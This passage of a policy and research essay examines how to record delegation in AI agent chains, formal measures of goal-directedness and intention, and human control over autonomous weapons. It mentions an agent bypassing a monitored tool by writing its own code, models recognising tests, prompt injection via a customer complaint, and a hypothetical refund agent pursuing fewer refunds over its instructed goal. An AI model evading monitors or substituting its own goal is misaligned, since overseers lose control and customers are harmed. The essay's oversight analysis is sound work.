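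A defender of the directive can reply that the officer remains responsible whatever the classification. Anyone who directs the use of such drones must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and an officer who approved a plan without asking for the list may not have done so. This is a fair answer about blame after the strike, but it does less to prevent the strike, because the senior review is supposed to establish beforehand that the design allows proper human judgment.

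In a civilian version of the chain, a manager at a retailer might approve a plan to close abusive accounts, an outside fraud company's agent might mark 31 customers, and the retailer's own subagent might close their accounts. The fraud company can say that it only supplies information, and the retailer can say that a manager approved the plan. European data protection law partly addresses this problem. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice focused on the score that in practice determined the outcome, even though a different company had produced it. The US directive has no similar rule for a list that in practice determines the target.

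### What research on delegation would add to the record

Recent research on delegation tries to control what passes from one link in the chain to the next, including authority. *HGC* (2026) deals with organisations that switch between suppliers of agents. It separates the runtime, which plans and coordinates the work, from the host, which controls permissions and keeps the authoritative record. Access to a tool doesn't by itself authorise an agent to use it. Approval of one exact order must not extend to a whole class of orders, and a material change needs a new decision.

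The chain that ends at the bread lorry has a related fault, because approval of a general purpose became approval of nine particular strikes. If the list of nine counted as a material change, it would have to go back for a decision, but *HGC* allows that decision to come from a person or a policy. Headquarters could write a policy that approves any supply vehicle in the marked area, and the drones would leave as before.

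*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that compliance can depend on the full sequence of steps, including exchanges with other agents. Its example is a bank that must keep its advisers and traders apart. An advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose answer may mix related information with the restricted data. Checking each step separately could miss the problem. For the planning agent, a rule covering the sequence could forbid any drone from leaving unless a person has approved that particular vehicle since the list last changed.

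Such rules fail if an agent can go around them. An agent that can run code might write its own function for sending email and bypass the tool that the company monitors. Nannini and colleagues therefore consider limiting an agent's privileges with controls outside the model one of the main security challenges for agents. In the planning agent's case, the scaffold would have to block the dispatch regardless of what the subagent wrote.

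The record also has to show which agent did what. If the orchestrator and both subagents use one account, the log may show only that "planning-agent" sent nine drones. Separate identities would let an investigator trace the list to the analysis subagent, the instruction to the orchestrator and the plan to the officer. Each identity would need to include the model version, since a later version might pick different vehicles.

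Responsibility is harder to record because it is partly a legal judgment. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which control and knowledge are so dispersed that nobody sees the whole risk. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their system. That link is difficult to establish when a model, a tool and a permission setting together cause the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already report.

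A useful record of the strike would list each handover, with the exact instruction, the approval for it and the result. It might show that the officer approved the purpose at 9:00, that the lorry first appeared in the analysis subagent's list at 9:14, and that the drones left at 9:16, when no one had opened the list. A court could then reject the claim that an operator had selected the lorry, even if the lawyers still disagreed about where the weapon system ended.

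Hacker and Holweg doubt that an autonomous agent can practically log every step of its decisions, given the technical difficulty and the storage and energy required. Recording only the handovers and the actions would take much less storage and energy. That record would omit why the analysis subagent chose the lorry, but it would show that no person chose it.

Such a record is easiest to keep when one organisation runs the whole chain. When the retailer uses an outside fraud company, that company holds the most important entry, the one that first names a customer. The retailer would have to secure access to it by contract before the first account is closed, and the fraud company might refuse to reveal its method, as SCHUFA did.

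## Formal measures of goal-directedness

A record of every handover would show what each part of an agent did, but not which outcome the agent was pursuing. The retailer's log would record the longer refund form and the five-day wait, but either "less fraud" or "fewer refunds" would explain both. Laws that refer to a system's objectives offer no method for choosing between these explanations. Since 2018, several groups of researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, have tried to supply such a method by defining goal-directedness mathematically.

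### Goals as good predictions

Most work on formal measures of goal-directedness starts from Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal predicts its behaviour well. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, in which the observer predicts behaviour from the system's construction and the laws of physics.

An observer can describe anything as an agent or as a device, so the two descriptions should be compared on how well they predict and how complicated they have to be. The examples in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) include a falling stone and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Newton's laws predict the stone's path directly, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A mechanical description of AlphaGo would be a huge list of numbers, while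 "it is trying to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

The thermostat is a borderline case because describing its mechanism ("switch the heating on below 19 degrees") is about as simple as describing its goal ("keep the room near 19 degrees").

### An agent model against a mechanical model

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a probability. They set up two collections of models. A "device" model goes straight from what the system senses to what it does, while an "agent" model picks the actions that best serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Each model assigns a probability to the behaviour that the observer saw. If *A* is the average for the agent models and *D* the average for the device models, and the observer starts with no preference between them, then

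probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

The experiment used a triangle moving through a small maze that contained four coloured balloons. The device models predicted each move from the previous move and the contents of the next cell. The agent models assumed that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent models gave its path a probability about 940 times higher than the device models did, which put the probability that it was an agent at 99.9%. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device models gave its path a probability more than 200 million times higher than the agent models did.

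A system can count as an agent without being efficient. One triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and it still counted because the balloon was so hard to reach.

The result depends on which models the observer allows. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. It looked like a device when the agent models had to keep a single goal, but looked almost certain to be an agent when they could switch goals. A manager can type a new instruction while the refund agent is working, so an inspector who assumed it had one goal all afternoon might conclude that it had no goal at all.

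The method also forces every system into one of two categories. It gave a randomly moving triangle a 92% probability of being a device, although neither kind of model predicted the triangle's movement well.

### Changing what the actions do

A system can produce a useful outcome by accident, as when a rock of exactly the right size blocks a pipe as well as a plug would. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that the method of Orseau and colleagues could classify such a rock as an agent, because the method is based only on what a system actually does.

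*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices, but a rock blocking a pipe will not grow if someone widens the pipe.

The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, compared with 30% if it tries to go left. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and the mouse has a chance to learn this, a mouse that pursues cheese will switch to the left.

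The same approach can separate a final goal from a means to it. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

An inspector could try this with the refund agent in a simulated shop where longer forms deter honest customers but not fraudsters, and tell the agent so. The agent should then stop lengthening the form if its goal is to reduce fraud, but it has no reason to stop if its goal is to reduce refunds.

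A thermostat fails this test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have a different effect. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on below 19 degrees and make the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way, because training would have produced different behaviour in a different environment, but the finished system is frozen and generally doesn't adapt.

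Language agents fit this last distinction badly. The model is frozen, but it can read a notice that the tool for closing accounts now only suspends them for a week, and it may act differently on the next round. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans are easy to test because an experimenter can explain a change to them in words. An experimenter can now do the same with language agents, so a refund agent can pass the test without its developer.

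Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but only under strict conditions. Among other things, the agent must always choose the best available action, and experimenters must be able to change every relevant part of its environment in a way it can respond to. A refund agent that misreads the notice about suspensions breaks the first condition. The procedure also returns only a yes or no, which doesn't help a regulator compare two agents.

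### A score in bits

A third construction, maximum entropy goal-directedness, gives a degree instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines it as how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices.

The calculation starts with a candidate goal. For each level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, the researchers work out how a system pursuing that goal would behave. Many patterns of behaviour could reach the same level, so they take the most random one, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to. This way the prediction assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how good it is at reaching it. They then choose the level of competence that best fits the system's actual choices and compare that prediction with a blind guess. For a choice between *n* options,

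score = average of [log₂(predicted probability of the option chosen) − log₂(1/*n*)]

The unit is the bit, the amount of information in one toss of a fair coin. Suppose there are two options, one of which serves the goal, and the system picks that one 90% of the time. The best-fitting prediction gives the two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a blind guess gives each 0.5. The score is then

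0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) − log₂(0.5) ≈ −0.137 − 0.332 + 1 ≈ 0.53 bits

| How often the system picks the option that serves the goal | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

The score rises slowly at first and steeply near the end. Going from 50% to 60% adds almost nothing, while going from 90% to 100% adds nearly half a bit.

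A system that picks the goal-serving option only 10% of the time also scores 0.53, because consistently avoiding an outcome is as predictable as consistently seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to systems that do worse than chance, and a regulator would surely want that distinction.

The score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. A refund agent with no access to the warehouse scores zero for preventing lost parcels, even if its reports mention them often. Scores also add up over a task. A choice between four options can contribute up to two bits, and a hundred choices between two options can contribute up to a hundred bits. An agent that works all night can therefore have a higher total than one that works for a minute without being any more single-minded.

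Goal-directedness scores are lower for easy goals than for hard ones. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target from one square to two, a perfect player's score fell by 43%, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence that the player was aiming for it.

### The refund agent and the thermostat

To apply the score to the refund agent, an inspector needs test cases in which the candidate goals lead to different choices. Suppose the inspector presents 100 cases, each with two possible changes to the refund form. In 80 of them, one change would reduce both fraud and requests more than the other. In the remaining 20, one change would reduce fraud more and the other would reduce requests more.

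Suppose the agent picks the change that serves both goals in all of the first 80 cases, and the change that reduces requests in all of the other 20. If every case counts equally, "less fraud" fits 80% of its choices and scores 0.28 bits per choice, while "fewer requests" fits all of them and scores 1. With only the first 80 cases, both goals would have scored 1, and the inspector could not have told which one the agent was pursuing.

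Even the better test leaves open the possibility that the agent is acting on a mistaken belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose goals are fairly obvious. When a dog heads for the kitchen, an observer can assume it wants food and work out where it thinks the food is. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. The refund agent might be trying to reduce fraud and wrongly believe that a longer form mostly deters fraudsters. The inspector could reduce this uncertainty by stating the effects of each change in the test case, though the agent might not believe what it is told.

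The inspector may not have to wait for long-term results. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some earlier state, its score for that earlier state is at least as high as its score for the distant outcome. If the agent can influence next quarter's fraud only through tonight's list of closed accounts, the inspector can look for evidence of the goal in that list.

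A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise gets the maximum score of 1 bit, because the goal of staying near 19 degrees predicts its every action. A refund agent that follows its instruction 90% of the time scores about half as much.

A broken thermostat can score as high as a working one. If its switch sticks in the "on" position during a week when the room never reaches 19 degrees, the same goal still predicts every choice. The difference appears only on the first warm day, because the score covers only behaviour under the conditions in which it was measured.

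| Method | Thermostat | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Borderline | Probably an agent, since no short rule produces its actions |
| Response to changed effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Not an agent without its designers | An agent if it changes course when its tools work differently |
| Score in bits (MacDermott and colleagues) | 1, the maximum for two options | 0.28 for "less fraud" and 1 for "fewer requests" in the example |

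Kenton and colleagues' method is the only one of the three that clearly separates the two systems, which it does by excluding the design process. The score is more useful for comparing possible goals for one system than for deciding which systems have goals.

### How hard language models try

Applying these ideas to language models raises a further problem, because a model can fail at a task from lack of effort or from lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities and resources it has for the goal it was given, and calculate

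goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In an example with invented numbers, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 centimetres. The model's towers would average 18 centimetres if it measured the blocks as carefully as it can, but they average 17. Its goal-directedness is therefore (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less capable model whose best possible average is 17 would score 1 for the same towers.

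To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. In one test, the model only had to work out the height of one block from measurements with random errors of about 10%. They then simulated how the whole task would have gone if the model had worked equally carefully throughout.

They gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic four such tasks, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Some tasks required planning two towers of equal height. In two of them, the simulation also replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted with passages from Wikipedia.

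Most models did not fully use their abilities, even on these small problems. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

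The models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks, and in a fairly similar order on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a collapsed tower. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a property of the model, distinct from its skill. For example, GPT-4o was excellent at building a tower to a given plan, but did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan.

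Prompting made only a moderate difference. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The encouraging prompt improved its towers and the discouraging one made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model stayed well below what its abilities allowed, so a retailer couldn't rely on a sentence in the prompt to make its agent read every order history carefully.

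All eight models are now far out of date. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the simulation's replies. The researchers measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't have to mean that a model has no goal. Developers may train models to be brief and finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead.

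### Maps and preferences in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from inside the model. In its experiments, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B moved through mazes to a goal square. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to an accident of the layout.

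When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. Collecting the useless key is a small example of a goal that nobody put in the prompt. An inspector would have found this goal only by including "collect the key" among the candidate goals.

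The researchers also trained a second program to reconstruct a map from the model's internal activity, showing where the model represented itself and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on this map. Many of the errors therefore looked like sensible moves based on an imprecise picture of the maze. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone isn't enough to judge goal-directedness.

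That conclusion seems right, but the reconstructed map is weak evidence for it. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real maze, compared with 82.5% on the reconstruction, so the reconstruction must have missed some of the information the model had.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same model in a single maze and inferred its preferences from its choices instead of assuming them. They used a prediction formula from the same family as the one used to calculate the score in bits. The inferred preferences correctly predicted 29.2% of new moves when the model had to answer immediately and 45.2% when it could reason first, compared with 25% for a random guess among the four possible moves.

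After reasoning, the model behaved more like a system with stable preferences, but those preferences still did not predict most of its moves. The method's limitations explain only part of this, because it worked much better on the moves of a perfect planner.

Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when questioned separately, that the way was blocked. This complicates the test of Kenton and colleagues, in which a system that pursues a goal should respond to what it knows about the effects of its actions. A refund agent could likewise understand that longer forms deter only honest customers and still lengthen the form.

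### Reading a goal before the action

An inspector might prefer to read the goal directly from the model. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this for small programming tasks in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave lists of two to four jobs, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, to a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model. They then looked for signs of the next job in the model's internal activity.

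They found such signs in 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that pick out relevant earlier text. They fed the output of these heads into a second run of the same model to get a plain English description of the next job. The description was at least partly right about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and more than 90% of the time a few tokens before the job began. When they transplanted the signal from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually wrote code for the same job in C++. The signal therefore represented what to do, not just which words came next.

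Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task in the prompt, compares it with the work so far and pursues what remains, rather than storing the goal. When they changed what the relevant attention heads read from the task description halfway through a job, the model switched to a different job.

If this also holds for larger agents, an inspector who wants to know an agent's goal has to examine both the model and the text the scaffold supplies at each round. It would also help explain why a hidden line in a customer's complaint can redirect an agent so easily.

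However, the prompt had spelled out these jobs. Reading "check for palindromes" from a model that has just received that instruction is much easier than finding "make refunds hard to request" in one that was told to reduce fraud. The researchers report that their method also gave informative readings for a model with deliberately harmful aims, which is encouraging, but an inspector would need to know how often the method misses such aims.

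### Choice of variables and frame of reference

The measures described so far all depend on what the person measuring chooses to look at, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. If the goal can refer to the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal can be described as doing exactly what it does. They therefore consider it uninformative to score a language model against the text it produces.

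Leaving out a variable causes the opposite error. If the retailer never counts the customers who give up on the form, no one can score the goal of making them give up, and the agent will look less goal-directed than it is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. A system with a low score may still have a goal, because the score means only that the evidence is weak.

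A computer can search through many possible goals instead of relying on a list, but it may miss the right one. In the grid with the cliff, the search returned goals that scored about 9% lower than the player's actual goal.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this dependence is unavoidable. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts what it does to that goal. Each condition, they argue, requires an arbitrary choice by the observer:

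- The boundary of the refund agent could include its subagents and tools, or only the model.
- Whether it originates an action depends on which causes the observer includes, such as the manager's instruction or a customer's message.
- Whether it has a meaningful goal depends on a principle for excluding silly ones. Without such a principle, a broken thermostat that always asks for 20 degrees has the goal of asking for 20 degrees, and a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
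- Whether it adapts depends on which changes count. A fixed model that answers different messages differently is adaptive in one sense and completely static in another.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. They argue philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states.

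Relative measurements can still be useful in law. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. Measures of an agent's goal-directedness have no such shared frame. A retailer, its model supplier and a customer's lawyer could each choose a reasonable one and get a different answer, so someone who isn't a party to the dispute has to choose the frame before the dispute arises.

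Even with an agreed frame, a goal-directedness score may not hold under new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits on how well an agent's past behaviour alone can predict what it will do in a new environment, even assuming that a world model guides its behaviour. A score from refund cases may therefore be of little use in predicting how the agent will handle a product recall. MacDermott and colleagues note that two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

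### High scores and dangerous systems

The score doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. An agent that sorts emails perfectly into two folders scores the maximum of 1 bit per choice. A planning agent that chooses the lawful target out of two options 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, and its mistakes can kill people. A rule that applied only above a certain score would cover the email sorter and might exempt the planning agent.

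Such a rule would also be easy to evade. Suppose a retailer's agent always picks the option that serves its goal and scores 1. The retailer could have the scaffold replace a fifth of the agent's choices with coin tosses. Half of those tosses would still select the goal-serving option, so the agent would pick it 90% of the time. This would lower its score to 0.53 and make it less reliable, but no safer.

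Researchers have better reasons for scoring a system's goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues point out that many of the most serious worries about AI, such as systems that deceive people or gather resources to reach a long-term goal, require a high degree of it. A developer could usefully track whether each new model pursues its goals more persistently than the last. Everitt and colleagues also observe that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness, since it is good to make money but not by fraud. A high score should therefore be judged by which goal it is for and what the system will do to reach that goal.

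### What a regulator would have to fix in advance

A regulator using such a measure would first have to specify the system. For the refund agent, this means the model version, prompt, tools, permissions and any subagents, since changing any of them could change the score. The regulator would also have to decide whether to count the clerk's approvals as part of the system or have testers score the agent's proposals before the clerk sees them.

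Choosing the candidate goals needs the most care. The retailer would naturally list only "less fraud". A regulator could require the list to include unwelcome goals that would produce similar results, such as fewer refunds, shorter conversations or more approvals from the clerk. Each goal needs a variable that someone records, so the retailer might have to start counting abandoned forms before anyone could run the test.

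The test cases have to include enough situations in which those goals conflict. Records of past work can't replace them, because MacDermott and colleagues' measure requires trying out different behaviour in the system's environment. The retailer would therefore have to provide a simulated shop. If the regulator also wanted to see how the agent responds when its actions have different effects, the rules would have to specify which effects testers change and how they tell the agent. Testers would have to do this without making the test obvious, since models often recognise tests.

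The regulator would also have to use scores per choice instead of totals, give negative scores to systems that avoid the goal, and decide whether a case about £3,000 counts for more than one about £3. Comparing goals is probably safer than setting a fixed threshold. The rule might require the instructed goal to score higher than every unwelcome goal on the list in the cases where they conflict. The thermostat's perfect score would then do no harm, because nobody would be using the score to decide what counts as an agent.

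Finally, the score is unreliable when the number of test cases is small. An agent that serves its instruction 90% of the time will usually do so in 16 to 20 of 20 test cases, which gives a score from 0.28 to 1. With 500 cases, the range narrows to roughly 0.45 to 0.62. If the regulator doesn't set the number of cases, a retailer could run several small tests and submit the best result.

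## Measuring intention and the human share of a decision

A goal-directedness score measures how well a goal predicts an agent's choices over many cases. A court usually has to decide a single case, such as one lengthened refund form or one destroyed lorry, and may need to know whether anyone or anything intended that result. Applying the criteria "selected by a human" and "without human intervention" requires a way to tell how much of a choice a person made. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of intention and several measures of human influence, and some of these distinguish cases that the legal criteria treat alike.

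### Guaranteeing the outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a thought experiment in which an outcome would happen whatever the agent did. The agent intended the outcome if, in that case, some other action would have been at least as good for the agent as the one it took.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this definition and illustrates it with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car with it. Bob intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have lit the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, since he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

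In symbols, an agent intended an outcome if

value of what it did ≤ value of an alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

The longer refund form prevented 30 fraudulent requests a week and 370 honest ones. Suppose the agent gains one point for each fraudulent request it prevents and loses two points for the effort of editing the form, so editing earns it 28 points. The agent intended the fall in fraud, because if that fall were guaranteed, it would leave the form alone and earn 30. It didn't intend to lose honest customers, because if only that loss were guaranteed, leaving the form alone would earn nothing and the agent would still edit it.

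Now suppose the agent gains a point for every request it prevents, honest or not. Editing the form is worth 398. If the loss of honest requests were guaranteed, leaving the form alone would be worth only 370, but if both effects were guaranteed, it would be worth 400, more than editing is. The definition allows several outcomes to count together as long as each is necessary, so this agent intended both.

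Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on which alternatives the analyst considers. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist funds a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, and turns down one that supports two schools and five clinics. If the only alternative considered is doing nothing, their definition implies that the philanthropist intended to help both schools and clinics. If the rejected programme is also considered, it implies that the philanthropist intended to help only the schools. Experts for a retailer and a customer could likewise reach different conclusions about what an agent intended by considering different alternatives.

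Ward and colleagues correct a different fault in the 2018 definition, its treatment of luck. In their example, an algorithm that recommends videos does best when a viewer happens to fall asleep with the app running. The algorithm can't make anyone fall asleep, yet under the 2018 definition it intends the viewer to keep watching only in this lucky case. Their definition counts an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the agent believes its choice makes a difference.

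### Testing language models for intention

An investigator rarely knows what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, in which the investigator guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to earlier experiments with a program trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the program, it still ran to the end. By this test, the program had not intended to get the coin, although that was the goal of the game.

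Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, then a leading language model. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

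A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence, which was supposed to guarantee that the user had this knowledge, also named the explosive. This probably caused the refusal, either by alerting GPT-4 to what the text was about or by making it give more weight to avoiding harm.

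This problem would be common with language agents, because a tester often has to guarantee an outcome by telling the agent about it. Ward and colleagues' definition also covers only a single decision. The behavioural test matches their main definition only if the system would choose the best action under every variation, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet this condition.

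*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a method for judging afterwards whether an agent acted intentionally. If the original events don't settle the question, the method generates similar scenarios until the evidence is sufficient or it reaches a set limit. An investigator could apply this to the refund form by rewording the guarantee each time to see whether the wording caused the result.

### Side effects in criminal law

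Criminal law often holds people responsible for side effects that these definitions leave out. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) sets out the legal categories of intent and adapts them to software. A person directly intends their aim and any step necessary to reach it, and obliquely intends a side effect that they know is almost certain to follow.

The standard example is someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the plane. The bomber doesn't want the passengers to die and would plant the bomb even if they were sure to survive. Under the formal definitions, their deaths are unintended. In England, a jury can find that the bomber intended to kill if death was virtually certain and the bomber knew it. The Model Penal Code, on which many US states have drawn, treats such a killing as done "knowingly", one step below "purposely".

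An unreliable bomb complicates this, because the passengers' deaths are then far from certain. Ashton therefore asks what would almost certainly happen if the plan succeeded. If the plane blows up, the passengers die, so the bomber obliquely intended their deaths even if the bomb had only a small chance of working.

The difference matters for the lorry from the bakery. The planning agent directed a drone at it to stop supplies, so destroying the lorry was a means to an end. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, whether the agent also intended the driver's death depends on how the analyst describes the events. The death is a side effect if "the drone hits the lorry" and "the driver dies" are separate events, but intended if they are a single event. The agent obliquely intended the death under either description, provided it had registered that someone was asleep in the cab.

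Oblique intent is also easier to prove, since a court doesn't have to identify the agent's aim. Experts could argue at length over whether the refund agent was trying to reduce fraud or reduce refunds. A court applying oblique intent would only need evidence that the agent expected honest customers to give up, perhaps from a forecast in its notes.

Ashton's definition of direct intent seems too broad because an agent can meet it without any identifiable aim, if it foresaw that its action could cause the result and another available action was less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this clause as a reflection of how courts infer purpose from conduct. But leaving the refund form alone was clearly less likely to drive customers away, so under this clause the loss of those customers would be directly intended. So would almost every other foreseeable side effect.

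*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even software that learns by trial and error, with no explicit planning, could plausibly have intentions. It uses the legal theorist Antony Duff's account, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that an action might bring it about and act because of that belief.

### What the officer intended

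The same definitions apply to people, so a law could treat an officer as having selected a target only if the officer intended to strike it. The officer who accepts forty nominations with one click would still have reason to click if any thirty-nine of the strikes were guaranteed, because the click would add the fortieth. Under these definitions, that officer intended all forty strikes without having read the list.

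But the officer did not intend to strike a bakery lorry. Both papers discuss the case of Louis, who is on his way to murder his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, and the pedestrian turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle in that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. The officer likewise intended to hit the vehicles on the list but did not know what one of them was.

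A test of intention can reveal an officer's lack of knowledge, which the phrase "selected by an operator" hides. It can't show how much of the selecting the officer did, because an officer who had personally found all forty vehicles would have intended the same forty strikes.

### Tracking and tracing

A well-known philosophical account makes human control depend on how the whole arrangement responds to human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two necessary conditions:

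- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking concerns what would have happened if things had been different. One example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a planning agent could identify supply vehicles well in tests because they were usually parked near soldiers, and then misidentify a baker's vehicle parked near soldiers as a supply vehicle.

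An inspector could test for tracking by adding a bread lorry to a simulated mission and seeing whether a drone sets off towards it. This tests the officer and the software together. They pass if the officer reads the target list and removes the lorry, but an officer who accepts the list unread has no effect on the result. Unlike the US directive, the test distinguishes between these two officers.

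The bakery chain also seems to fail the tracing condition, because no single person meets both parts of it. The officer knows who will take the blame but not how the analysis subagent interprets "supplying this unit". The subagent's engineers know how loosely it interprets such phrases but assume that an officer checks the list. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost the same situation, in which programmers understand a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

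They disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They think good design and suitable limits could in principle keep a highly autonomous weapon under human control. Changing the surroundings can also help, as when a city gives self-driving cars their own lanes to keep them apart from cyclists.

The account is harder to use as a legal criterion because it leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track more distant ones. The refund agent responded well to the instruction to reduce fraud, but not to the retailer's broader reasons for having a refund policy. A statute would have to list the facts that must change the system's behaviour, such as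 a civilian cargo, and set a pass rate for each.

Control in this sense also doesn't make an attack lawful, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an illegal attack can satisfy both conditions.

### Available and exercised influence

Researchers also measure influence in bits, the unit of the goal-directedness scores. One such measure is empowerment, which *Empowerment* (2013) defines as the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what it later perceives. In symbols,

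empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

where *A* is the action, *S* is what follows, *I* is the information they share, and the maximum covers every way of distributing choices among the available actions. A switch connected to nothing gives a person 0 bits, a working on-off switch gives 1 bit, and four buttons with four different, reliable effects give 2 bits.

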